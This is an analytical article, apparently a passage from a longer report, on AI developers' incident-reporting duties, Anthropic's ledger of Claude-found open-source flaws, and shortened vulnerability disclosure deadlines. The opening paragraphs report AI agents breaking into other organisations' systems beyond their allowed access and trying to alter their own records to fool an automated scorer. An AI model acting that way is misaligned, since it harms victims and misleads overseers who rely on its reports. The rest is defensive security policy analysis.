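California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

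The Act defines these incidents narrowly. Most of the definition requires death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and none of the known break-ins came close to that. One part, which might fit the Hugging Face case, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents tried to alter their own records, but OpenAI could reply that they were nearly always trying to fool an automated scorer, not its staff.

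In two of the cases, the companies disclosed the incidents sooner than the Act's 15-day limit would have required. OpenAI did so the day after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic six days after it found its first three incidents. OpenAI took twice the 15-day limit to notify Services Australia. But a report to California would not have helped the agency much, because the Act requires developers to inform the state but not the victim.

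Data breach laws generally require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, which doesn't help much when that organisation hasn't noticed the intruder. A developer that finds a break-in by its own agent is unusual in being both the intruder and the only party that knows, so requiring it to warn the victim within a few days would fill this gap. The developer could send what it knows at first and correct it later, as Anthropic did with its July account.

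Criminal law is an awkward way to handle these incidents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw no malicious intent by OpenAI, and it was unclear in July whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint. Australia prohibits computer intrusion, but its government set up a taskforce to consider whether the Medicare breach was an offence and whether existing law suits AI agents. The breach has also strengthened the government's case for a dedicated AI safety law, which it may introduce in 2027.

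## Anthropic's open-source disclosure ledger: from finding to patch

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws that its Claude models had found in 680 open-source projects. Since May, it has published running totals on a dashboard and a ledger of the findings it has reported or plans to report. The ledger excludes flaws that Project Glasswing's partners find in their own software, but it lets outsiders follow thousands of others after a model has found them. Most of those still need a person to deal with them.

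### How a finding moves through the pipeline

A finding starts as a candidate, which may be a crash that Claude has caused or only a theory about a weakness. Claude found, for example, that a malformed subtitle file makes libass, a library that draws subtitles on video, read past the end of a block of memory. On the standard route, a candidate like this goes through five steps:

1. One of Anthropic's six outside triage firms tries to reproduce it and rates its severity.
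2. If the flaw is real, the firm's report goes privately to the project's maintainers. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the report states that AI found the flaw and includes a suggested patch if the company has one.
3. The maintainers respond. Anthropic counts any response as an acknowledgement, so this figure does not show how many maintainers agreed with the report.
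4. The project releases a patch.
5. The maintainers publish an advisory, which may be a CVE record or a notice on GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code. This step is optional, and some projects release fixes without it.

Anthropic calls a flaw "disclosed" after the second step, although the public still knows nothing about it.

Most reports have gone directly to maintainers, without passing through the outside firm. In May, Anthropic said that maintainers had asked to receive these reports without triage. In November, it described such requests as only one reason for reporting directly. Anthropic's staff may have checked some of these findings themselves, as they did with the wolfSSL flaw. Of the 1,129 findings that Anthropic had reported directly by 22 May, Mythos Preview had rated only 175 high or critical.

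In October Anthropic turned the shortcut into a free service called OSS Scanner, because its models were producing findings faster than it could check them. By then it had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws and reviewed about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The service scans enrolled projects periodically and sends the model's reports straight to the maintainers, who have to check the findings themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

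Early evidence suggests that the quality of unchecked reports is fairly good. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that penetration testers assessed 97 findings that an early version of the scanner had rated high or critical. Anthropic said that 85 met its criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, said that AI reports had been appalling about 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's, including the model's raw output, were as good as human-written reports and sometimes better.

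### The counts in May and November

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported after a firm's review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
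| Advisories | 88 | 733 |

The two columns are not fully comparable. The May figures cover Mythos Preview, while the November figures also include other Claude models. The last row also changed meaning. In May it counted patched flaws that had an advisory. In November it counted every identifier, whether or not a patch existed, and one flaw can have several, so there can be more advisories than patches. For example, a single wolfSSL flaw has two CVE numbers. Conversely, one GitHub notice for the remote-desktop program FreeRDP covers three findings.

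**True positives.** Anthropic reports a true positive rate of 94.2%, meaning that the outside firms rejected 367 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. The true positives include real bugs that someone else had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because normal use of the program never reaches the faulty code. The rate does not cover direct reports, which made up 63% of everything maintainers had received by November.

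A real bug is also not necessarily a security problem. On 5 November OSS Scanner sent 45 vulnerability reports to the curl project, whose lead developer describes the results (Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*). His team decided that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. Following the advice in the remaining report would have created the weakness it described.

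Of the scanner's 45 findings, 41 (91%) were real bugs, which is close to the outside firms' figure, but only 11% counted as vulnerabilities. The sample was a harsh test because Claude had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity and curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability. An Anthropic researcher also used OSS Scanner to find one of the worst curl flaws in a long time. The flaw could, in rare circumstances, let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file.

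Total reports, direct reports and acknowledgements were all lower in the November figures than in those of 2 October. Anthropic explains that it stopped counting many reported findings that had turned out to duplicate its other findings, along with some it had withdrawn.

The correction seems to have been large. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in October it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers. If that number covers the same reports as the 3,225 in the November column, Anthropic removed about a third of them. The new totals are more accurate, but some maintainers had presumably already read duplicate reports of the same bug.

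Anthropic's count of patches is probably too low. When a maintainer publishes an advisory, Anthropic can see that the flaw is fixed. When a maintainer fixes a bug quietly, Anthropic has to use Claude to search for the change, and it expects to miss some. It also counts only patches made after the report. But it counts a patch as soon as the project releases it, even if hardly anyone has installed it.

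### Twenty-one reports and three patches a day

Between 22 May and 2 November, a period of 164 days, the number of reported findings rose by 3,491 (about 21 a day) and the number of patches by 532 (about 3.2 a day). On 2 November, 4,458 reported findings had no recorded patch. At 3.2 patches a day, maintainers would need about 1,370 days, or nearly four years, to fix them all if Anthropic reported nothing new. If both rates continued, the backlog would instead grow by about 18 findings a day.

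These calculations show that Anthropic reports flaws much faster than projects release fixes for them, but they can't be used to predict when the backlog will clear. Some of the 4,458 will never get a patch, because maintainers will reject the report or decide that the bug is too trivial to fix. Others already have a patch that Anthropic has missed. Some of the reports were only days old on 2 November, so maintainers had not had a fair chance to act on them. The pace of repair could also change a lot if projects get more help or if maintainers come to trust patches written by AI.

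An average also doesn't show which flaws maintainers fix first. By May, they had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws that Anthropic estimated to be of high or critical severity (14%), but only 22 of the other 1,066 (2%). If they still fix the worst flaws first, they could remove most of the danger long before they have dealt with most of the reports.

A similar mismatch exists earlier in the pipeline, where Claude produced about 91 new candidates a day over the same period while the outside firms reviewed about 27 findings. The gap seems to have widened recently, as the number of candidates rose from a little over 29,000 in early October to nearly 38,000 on 2 November. Better models may have caused the jump, or Anthropic may have scanned more code.

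In June, VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to get through all 23,019 candidates at its pace so far, which was 1,596 findings sent to maintainers in roughly 60 days (*Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). He acknowledged that triage might rule out many of the candidates. By November Anthropic had about 15,000 more candidates, and its average pace since May had been slightly slower than Garrity assumed, though that average leaves out reports Anthropic later removed.

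### Confirmed flaws that nobody has reported

Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partners have confirmed many flaws that they have not yet reported, because they lack the capacity. The November update does not give their number, but the other figures put the upper limit at 4,147. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, and Anthropic had reported 1,862 of those. The same subtraction for May gives 1,259.

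The true number is smaller than 4,147 because that count includes bugs that other people had already reported, bugs that maintainers would not fix, and perhaps some that Anthropic had sent by the direct route. In May, the company also said it still had to report 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity, about two-thirds of the 1,259. If the same share held in November, about 2,700 serious flaws were waiting to be reported, but this is a rough guess because the mix of findings may have changed.

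While a flaw is in this queue, the maintainers cannot fix it or suggest a workaround, and someone else may find it, as has already happened. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 published findings that the projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. He had noticed the first cases in June, including a flaw in Temporal, a tool for running long computing jobs. He also described an OpenSSL flaw that the security company AISLE had supplied a fix for well before Anthropic's report.

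The people who first found these flaws reported them to the maintainers. An attacker would not, and the flaw would look the same in Anthropic's queue either way. The low number of known attacks on Anthropic's published findings is little comfort here, because a flaw that nobody has reported usually has no CVE record to which anyone could link an attack.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, says that the company is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, and that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Anthropic uses this to justify giving maintainers less time before it publishes. The same argument applies even more strongly to flaws that maintainers have not heard about. The deadline starts only when Anthropic reports a flaw, so a confirmed flaw can stay in its queue for a year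 without breaking any deadline. The policy states only that the company aims to notify maintainers as soon as possible.

Anthropic and the six firms hold instructions for reproducing flaws in widely used software, and the maintainers have no patch under way for them. These instructions would be valuable to a thief, as customers' stored sessions would be.

Sending maintainers all the confirmed findings immediately would not fix the bugs. A volunteer who receives 200 reports in a week may take longer to notice the two serious ones. Anthropic promises to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending a large number of reports to one project. For reports of minor bugs, waiting at Anthropic is probably no worse than waiting in the maintainer's inbox.

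Holding back a critical flaw that a firm has confirmed is much harder to justify. Anthropic prioritises serious findings, but its published totals do not show how long those findings wait. It could tell each project how many confirmed flaws it holds and how severe they are, without giving the details, and let the maintainers decide how many reports to take. OSS Scanner offers something similar to projects with time to spare, but the findings that wait longest are probably in projects whose maintainers have no spare time.

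### What the hashes prove

The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November, and for most of them the public sees little more than a hash, a date and a severity rating. The hash lets Anthropic commit to the text of a finding before that text is safe to publish.

To make a fingerprint of a finding, Anthropic first writes the finding in a fixed format. The text includes the project's name, the flaw's place in the code, the severity ratings, a description and the steps to reproduce the flaw. It also includes a separate fingerprint of the proof-of-concept, the file or program that demonstrates the flaw. Anthropic then runs the text through a public algorithm called SHA-3-512, which turns any text into a string of 128 characters. Changing a single letter of the text produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text that produces the same string. The string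 does not reveal the text, so Anthropic can publish it while the flaw is still unpatched.

The ledger then fills in gradually:

- Before the maintainers get the report, readers see only the hash and the date on which Anthropic says it committed to the finding.
- After the report, they also see its status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery.
- When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic adds the project and the type of bug, and normally publishes the original text.

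If the published text produces the hash in the ledger, Anthropic has not changed the text since listing the hash. For example, it could not have rewritten a vague early report to include details that the maintainers discovered while fixing the bug.

Anthropic also promises never to remove a hash, so an abandoned finding stays in the list, marked as withdrawn. This makes it harder to publish the successes and quietly drop the failures. However, if Anthropic withdraws a finding before publishing it, readers see only the hash and the date. They cannot tell whether the finding was a false alarm, a duplicate of a known issue, or a text that Anthropic reworded and entered again under a new hash.

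**Seriousness.** A matching hash shows what Anthropic wrote, not whether it was correct. Anthropic compares Claude's severity ratings with the outside firms' for 1,868 findings in the ledger, and the two agree exactly in 88% of cases. In May, reviewers upheld only 62% of the high and critical ratings they checked. The higher figure may partly reflect which findings are in the ledger. Anthropic reports serious flaws first, so a finding that a firm marked down to low is less likely to be included.

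Maintainers disagree with Claude more often. In September, Garrity looked at findings that both had rated and found that Claude had called 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had called 51.3% high or critical. Anthropic says this is because projects often have their own severity rules, which Claude cannot access when rating findings. That is plausible, but the maintainers' ratings are more useful because maintainers know how people use the software. Garrity objects that Anthropic does not publish the scoring details behind its ratings, so outsiders cannot find out why the two sets of ratings differ.

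**Completeness.** Anthropic chooses which findings to hash. Its severity comparison covers all 1,868 firm-reviewed findings in the ledger, but the firms had confirmed 6,009. According to Infosecurity Magazine, only 193 entries were awaiting a report. Most of the confirmed but unreported flaws therefore do not appear even as a hash, so outsiders could not tell if Anthropic dropped one. Anthropic either does not plan to report these flaws or has not yet listed them.

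The commitment date comes from Anthropic's own records, and the company warns that it can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. The ledger opened on 22 May, so a March date in it rests on Anthropic's word. Other records sometimes support Anthropic's dates. For instance, wolfSSL reserved a CVE number on 30 March, which fits Anthropic's claim that it reported the flaw on 26 March.

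People who save copies of the ledger can at least show that an entry existed by a certain day. The Oracle engineer Alan Coopersmith noted on a public mailing list on 23 May that Anthropic's list had up to 1,611 entries. An outside timestamping service could show that each hash existed on the day Anthropic computed it, at very little cost.

### Totals that do not reconcile

Garrity has compared the dashboard with the ledger several times since June, and he concluded in September that the figures don't reconcile. He praises Anthropic for doing this work publicly enough that others can examine it. He also suspects that AI helps maintain the ledger and that people don't review it enough.

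Some of the problems he found were simple omissions. In June the ledger omitted CVE-2026-4747, the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had used to advertise the model, and it gave CVE numbers for only 14 of its 27 fixed flaws, although all 27 had one. The FreeBSD flaw was listed by November. In September he counted 82 CVE records in the main ledger but 70 in the separate CVE list. Part of the difference could arise if several findings share a record, but Anthropic has not explained it.

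The biggest discrepancy concerns patches:

| | Patched, on the dashboard | Fixed, in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| May dashboard, June ledger | 97 | 27 |
| September | 421 | 202 |
| November | 629 | 217 |

Garrity's claim in VulnCheck's November post that repairs have nearly stopped is probably wrong. He relies on the right-hand column to conclude that Anthropic's programme gained only 15 fixes in two months while adding nearly 12,000 findings, but the dashboard's patch count rose by 208 over the same period. His own list of 442 CVE records also suggests that 217 is too low.

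He seems to be right that the ledger is out of date. Projects had patched 421 flaws by the time of his September post, but the ledger still showed only 217 after its November update, 55 days later. Anthropic may mark a flaw as fixed only when it publishes the finding, and its policy was to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full details. That would explain why the most recent patches are missing, but all 421 should have passed the 45-day wait by the November update. Anthropic also acknowledged in November that it had not published some serious findings whose 90-day deadline had passed.

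VulnCheck also finds it odd that the true positive rate rose to 94.2% while Anthropic marked more than 1,600 entries as duplicates and withdrew 419. Anthropic's definitions explain most of this. A duplicate of a real bug still counts as a true positive, and a withdrawn entry may only have had its text corrected. Many of the duplicates also seem to have come from the direct route, which the rate excludes. The figures are therefore compatible, but the rate is a poor measure of how many useful reports maintainers receive.

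Schneier wrote in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that there was "something fishy about the data". Anthropic had already given three reasons for the low number of patches in its May update: most of the reported flaws were still within the 90 days that maintainers had to fix them, its count left out some patches, and the maintainers were overloaded.

The November figures allow a rough test of the first reason, because every report counted in May was by then more than 160 days old. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 findings, only 39% of the findings would have been fixed. The real share must be lower because some patches went to later reports, unless many of the May findings were among the duplicates that Anthropic later removed, which could make it higher. Time alone has therefore not been enough, and the other two reasons must explain most of the findings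 that remain unpatched. Outsiders cannot tell how much each of the two contributes. They could see whether serious flaws are getting fixed if Anthropic published the share of reports patched after 90 and 180 days, broken down by severity and route.

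## Disclosure deadlines: from 90 days to 30

By November 2026, projects had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, according to Anthropic. That month Anthropic decided to give maintainers less time before disclosing flaws publicly. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-days in widely used products, had announced a similar change three days earlier. Both believe that attackers now find flaws and study patches so quickly that keeping a flaw secret for a long time protects users less than it used to.

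### Why researchers set deadlines

A vendor that receives a private report of a flaw has little reason to hurry. Its customers don't know about the flaw, so they aren't asking for a fix, and its programmers have other work. A deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry, because the researcher will publish the details on a known date. But vendors only believe the deadline if researchers sometimes publish before a fix is ready, and then attackers learn about a flaw that users can't yet patch.

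Project Zero has published flaws that Apple and Microsoft had not fixed within 90 days, and MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) describes the controversy that followed. Project Zero kept the deadline but allowed up to 14 more days if the vendor had already scheduled a patch. By January 2020 vendors were fixing 97.7% of its reports within 90 days, according to Security Magazine's *Google Announce's Project Zero's Full 90-Day Disclosure Policy* (2020). Most vendors can evidently meet a deadline they take seriously, although the figure doesn't show how long they would have taken without one.

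In 2020 the team tried publishing on day 90 even when the vendor had fixed the flaw much earlier. It hoped that vendors would release patches sooner to give users more time to install them. Willis (2021) reports that patching did not speed up much, and that vendors still worried about details coming out before most users had updated. Project Zero therefore adopted the "90 + 30" rule:

- If the vendor fixed the flaw within 90 days, Project Zero published the technical details 30 days after the fix.
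- If the vendor did not, Project Zero published on day 90, unless it had granted the 14-day grace period.
- If attackers were already using the flaw, the vendor had 7 days instead of 90.

Willis expected to shorten both periods gradually and thought 84 + 28 days likely for 2022, but 90 + 30 days remained in place until November 2026.

Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, thinks AI has made all the assumptions behind a 90-day wait false. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* summarises the assumptions he sets out: the person who reports a flaw is probably the only one who knows about it; anyone else will take a while to find it, so the vendor has ample time to fix it; and attackers need days or weeks to work out an exploit from the patch.

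### The new timetables

Under its new "Full X" policy, Project Zero publishes the details of a flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced the policy on 13 November. X is 90 for now and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Project Zero no longer allows an extra 30 days for installing patches or a 14-day grace period.

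The current stage is almost the same rule that Project Zero dropped in 2021 because vendors didn't patch faster under it. It is unlikely to work much better this time, so the pressure to patch faster has to come from the later cuts to the deadline. The fixed date is also meant to reduce administrative work, because under Full X the publication date no longer depends on whether a flaw is fixed. Project Zero often had to write to a vendor several times before they agreed on that, and it now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

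A few exceptions remain. If attackers are already using a flaw, Project Zero publishes after 7 days. It may publish at once if somebody else has made the details public, and it will publish early if the vendor asks. It can also delay publication to prevent very large-scale harm, but Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* records only five such exceptions in 12 years, including those for Spectre and Meltdown, which are flaws in processor design.

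On 16 November, Anthropic announced new deadlines of 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for all others. They apply to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, and earlier reports keep the 90-day deadline. Reporting a serious flaw on 1 January instead of 31 December therefore moves the maintainer's deadline from 31 March to 31 January.

Anthropic's policy is more flexible than Project Zero's. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are using the flaw, Anthropic aims to publish after 7 days, but may extend this by another 7. If a maintainer hasn't answered after 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the report to an outside coordinator (an organisation that helps researchers reach vendors) and to publish when the deadline expires. It will also agree on a separate timetable for flaws that nobody can fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure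 or in a technical standard that many products follow.

Two details could weaken the new deadlines. First, Anthropic has not consistently enforced its old 90-day deadline, and it has now given maintainers another 30 days for serious flaws that were still unpublished after 90. If it lets those dates pass too, maintainers will have little reason to expect it to enforce a shorter deadline. Second, the new deadlines do not cover findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner. Most of Anthropic's reports so far have not gone through the outside firms, so many future reports could have no deadline unless Anthropic's own staff review the findings.

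OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (22 September 2025) sets no default deadline for publishing a flaw, and OpenAI does not seem to have replaced the policy since. OpenAI normally publishes only with the vendor's consent, but it may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are using the flaw, the vendor can't be reached, or the vendor has not acted with appropriate diligence.

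OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explained that its models would probably find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix properly. That is a fair reason to allow extensions, but a weaker one for setting no initial deadline, because a vendor then can't tell when OpenAI will disclose the bug. The explanation also predates the 2026 models, and by August 2026 OpenAI itself was warning that the window for cyber defence was narrowing.

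### One flaw under each policy

Suppose a researcher reports a high-severity flaw on 1 March 2027, and the vendor either releases a patch on 20 March, which is day 19, or never releases one.

| Policy | Patch on 20 March | No patch |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, old 90 + 30 rule | Full details on 19 April | Full details on 30 May |
| Project Zero, Full 60 | Full details on 30 April | Full details on 30 April |
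| Anthropic, old rule | Full details on 4 May | Publication on 30 May |
| Anthropic, new rule | First details once the patch is out, full details on 19 April | Publication on 31 March, or 14 April with an extension |
| OpenAI | No set date, usually with the vendor's consent | No set date, at OpenAI's discretion |

The change is large for the vendor that never patches, which loses a month under Project Zero's policy and two under Anthropic's. The fast vendor does slightly better under Full 60 than under the old Project Zero rule, because its users get 41 days to install the patch before the details appear, instead of 30. That advantage disappears in 2028, when Full 30 would give the same users only 11 days.

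Most of the dates in the table are for full technical details, which explain a flaw well enough to reproduce it and often include code that demonstrates it. Defenders can use much less detail. A notice that a product has a serious flaw and needs an update lets an administrator plan the work and reveals less to an attacker.

Project Zero separates the two most clearly. Since 2025 it has announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which vendor and product are affected and when the deadline expires. In the example, that notice would appear around 8 March. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks that was reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January. Willis wanted the notices to help companies that build someone else's component into their own products, such as a phone maker that uses another firm's chip, because they may otherwise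 not know that a fix is coming. He argued that a notice without technical details would not help attackers. That was probably right in 2025, but somebody with a capable model might now benefit from knowing which product to search, especially if the product is small.

Anthropic aims to share details "publicly with defenders" once a patch is out or the deadline passes, whichever happens first, but normally withholds the full technical details until 30 days after the patch. Attackers can also read anything public, so the protection depends on how much the early version leaves out, which the policy doesn't specify. The policy also doesn't make clear how much Anthropic would publish on day 30 if there were no patch. Presumably Anthropic could publish everything, because the 30-day wait only starts with a patch.

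### How much a shorter secret helps

The case for shorter deadlines depends on how likely someone else is to find the flaw while it is secret. In a simple model, other people find a given flaw independently, at a constant average rate of r per day. The chance that nobody finds it in t days is exp(−rt), so the chance that at least one person does is 1 − exp(−rt).

Nobody has published a reliable value for r, so the rates below are only illustrative.

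| Illustrative rate | 30 days | 45 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One finder per 1,000 days (r = 0.001) | 3% | 4% | 6% | 9% |
| One finder per 100 days (r = 0.01) | 26% | 36% | 45% | 59% |
| One finder per 10 days (r = 0.1) | 95% | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Cutting 90 days to 30 helps most in the middle row, where it lowers the chance of rediscovery by 33 percentage points. It helps little with a flaw that almost nobody else would find, because the secret was fairly safe anyway, or with one that someone finds every ten days, because a month is far too long. In this model, the gain peaks when someone finds the flaw about every 55 days. If AI keeps raising r, a 30-day deadline could soon be as outdated as a 90-day one.

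The model's rate, r, includes every finder, and many of them are honest. If only one in ten is an attacker, the rate that matters for users is a tenth of r. The model also assumes a constant rate, but a new AI model could lead many people to the same bug in the same week.

A shorter deadline protects users only if it makes the vendor fix the flaw sooner. Suppose a vendor would take 80 days to fix a flaw under a 90-day deadline, and attackers would take 1,000 days on average to find it themselves. The chance that an attacker finds the flaw before the fix is about 8%. If a 30-day deadline gets the fix out on day 30, the chance falls to 3%. But if the vendor still needs 80 days, the researcher publishes the flaw on day 30, and any attacker can learn of it 50 days before users have a patch.

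With these made-up figures, the shorter deadline increases the overall chance that an attacker knows about an unfixed flaw if more than about 5% of such vendors miss it. With a hostile finder every 100 days, that threshold rises to about 39%. The calculation favors the shorter deadline by treating a flaw known to one secretive attacker as no less dangerous than a flaw published to the world. But it also ignores what defenders can do with published details, such as switching off the affected feature or watching for attacks, which favors the longer deadline. Even with these simplifications, it shows that the argument depends as much on how many vendors miss the deadline as on how often people rediscover flaws.

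### The evidence on rediscovery

Anthropic and Project Zero both say rediscovery is becoming more likely, but neither gives figures. Both teams are in a good position to know, since they work with maintainers who receive reports from many other people. Their claims are plausible, but without figures, outsiders can't use them to choose between a 30-day deadline and a 60-day one.

Most of the public evidence consists of individual cases. Anand reported a flaw that let customers of an online store buy things without paying, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. A vendor employee described waves of nearly identical reports within days of someone using an AI tool to find a flaw. Anand asks how many others find such a flaw and don't report it.

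Ten other reports in 42 days is about one every four days. At that rate, the model gives an 81% chance that someone else finds the flaw within a week, so even Anthropic's deadline for flaws under attack would be slow. But Anand presumably chose the example because it was extreme, and a mistake in a shop's checkout may be much easier to find than a memory error deep in an operating system. Rediscovery happens in more demanding code too, as shown by the wolfSSL flaws that a Korean team also reported and the 18 findings that projects had fixed before Anthropic reported them. These cases don't provide a rate, because nobody knows how many comparable flaws were found only once.

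Anthropic could fairly easily measure how often other honest finders report the same flaws. It could take all the flaws it confirmed in a given month and count how many someone else also reported within 30, 60 and 90 days. The count would miss attackers, who don't file reports, but it would be much better than anecdotes.

### What happened with Dirty Frag

The best-known broken embargo of 2026 involved Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. People often cite the case as proof of rediscovery. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* reports that the researcher Hyunwoo Kim told the kernel's maintainers about the flaws on 29 and 30 April and sent patches to the kernel's networking mailing list. On 7 May he gave the details to a private list for the companies and groups that distribute Linux. They agreed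 to keep the flaws secret until 12 May so they could prepare their updates together.

The embargo lasted less than a day. An unrelated third party published the details and an exploit for one of the flaws on 7 May, and Kim then published the rest with the distributors' agreement. No distribution had a patch ready. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's security team confirmed within 24 hours that attackers were using Dirty Frag.

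The Decoder and iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* attribute the leak to people who had independently found the same kind of flaw. But SiCk (2026), who wrote one of the public exploits, says in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* that he built it from the public fix. One of the patches had gone into the networking team's public code on 5 May, two days before the embargo began, and another security researcher had drawn attention to it.

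SiCk speaks only for his own exploit, so somebody else may have found the flaw independently. But if his account is right, at least part of this case is evidence of how fast people can exploit a published fix, not of rediscovery. It also has little to do with the length of deadlines, since the embargo lasted only five days and covered information that was already partly public. A shorter embargo would not have helped unless the distributors had received the details before the fix appeared.

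Within about a week of Dirty Frag, researchers published another kernel flaw, Fragnesia. In a message quoted in *Re: Linux kernel LPE* (Schaumann, 2026), Kim said that one of the Dirty Frag patches had accidentally made Fragnesia reachable. The same post points to a page by Fragnesia's publishers, which claims that every version with Dirty Frag also had Fragnesia, so the cause was in dispute. Still, a fix written under pressure can introduce a new problem, and a shorter deadline leaves less time to look for one.

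### From patch to exploit

The evidence that attackers can work quickly from a patch is stronger, though it also relies on a few striking cases. With a language model's help, Anand turned the published changes from a set of React security fixes into a working exploit in 30 minutes. Such work used to take experienced specialists days.

In October, attackers tried to exploit PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind many websites. The Symantec analyst Dick O'Brien said that the first reported attempts came 19 minutes after disclosure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*. Amazon had detected one attempt four days before the flaws became public, so somebody knew about them early, but it is unclear whether they found the flaws independently or learned of them from a leak.

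The same article cites the Zero Day Clock, a website that estimates the time between a flaw's publication and its first confirmed use in an attack. The average fell from a week in 2025 to a day in 2026, and the project expects it to reach one minute in 2027. The forecast is an extrapolation and deserves little weight. The averages also cover only flaws with a confirmed attack, and most flaws never have one. Microsoft fixed 1,407 flaws in its October update and confirmed that attackers were already using one of them, according to Help Net Security's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). Some attacks go unnoticed, but an administrator choosing what to patch on the first day should not assume that attackers will use all 1,407.

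Given this speed, Project Zero's Silvanovich treats the time from patch to exploit as zero, which she calls "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". If attackers can work out the flaw from the patch, withholding the explanation for another month mostly keeps it from defenders, who could use it to test the fix, look for similar bugs and write rules that detect attacks. The delay may also give users a false sense of security.

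Anthropic still waits 30 days after a patch before publishing technical details, down from 45. A written explanation with demonstration code saves attackers work, and not every attacker has a capable model or the skill to direct one. In late April, for example, a team called Xint Code published the Copy Fail flaw, which it had found with a one-hour AI scan. A 732-byte script could take over nearly any Linux system released since 2017, and Iranian attackers were using the flaw within days. If they relied on the published details, a delay would have given defenders some more time to patch.

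The two policies also reward vendors differently. Under Anthropic's policy, a maintainer who releases a patch, even on day 29, gets a further 30 days of partial secrecy. A vendor working with Project Zero gets no extra time, so each day it saves in writing the patch gives its users another day to install it before disclosure. Project Zero's policy is the better incentive if vendors care about their users' exposure. Experience in 2020 suggests that many cared less than Project Zero had hoped.

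### Who pays for the shorter deadline

The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that under Project Zero's plan maintainers are "just going to burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Silvanovich replied that volunteer-run projects had taken less than 30 days to fix every bug Project Zero reported to them in 2026, except one that took 31.

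Her reply is the best evidence for a 30-day deadline, because such a low failure rate would be well under the break-even points above. But that rate comes from projects that received a limited number of carefully documented reports from one respected team, whereas Anthropic has sent thousands. A maintainer who can fix one serious bug in a month may be unable to fix forty, even if each deadline is reasonable on its own.

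VulnCheck counted 100,000 new vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, more than twice the total for all of 2025. Josh Bressers, who runs its disclosure work, thinks the industry is well past the point where patching faster is enough. Anthropic's promise to agree on a pace with maintainers helps only if others aren't sending large batches of reports at the same time.

Vendors consulted by Project Zero also objected that a strict deadline can make them fix a flaw that is about to become public before a worse one that isn't. Suppose a vendor is on day 25 of Project Zero's deadline for a moderately serious flaw, and has also received a report of a critical flaw from a customer who has set no date. Users would be safer if the vendor fixed the critical flaw first, but missing the deadline would hurt its reputation more.

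Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys called this a fair response but told Infosecurity Magazine that "the alternative was letting attackers set the deadline". That is a good argument for deadlines, but it doesn't solve the vendor's problem, since attackers may be just as close to finding the customer's flaw. The distortion would shrink if most researchers used similar deadlines. OpenAI's open-ended policy works against this, because a busy vendor can safely leave OpenAI's reports until last.

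Vendors also told Project Zero that some of them might stop trying if they could not meet the new limit, so the team phased it in over more than a year. The schedule seems sensible for large companies that can use the time to improve how they test and deliver updates, but a volunteer project probably has no money to do the same.
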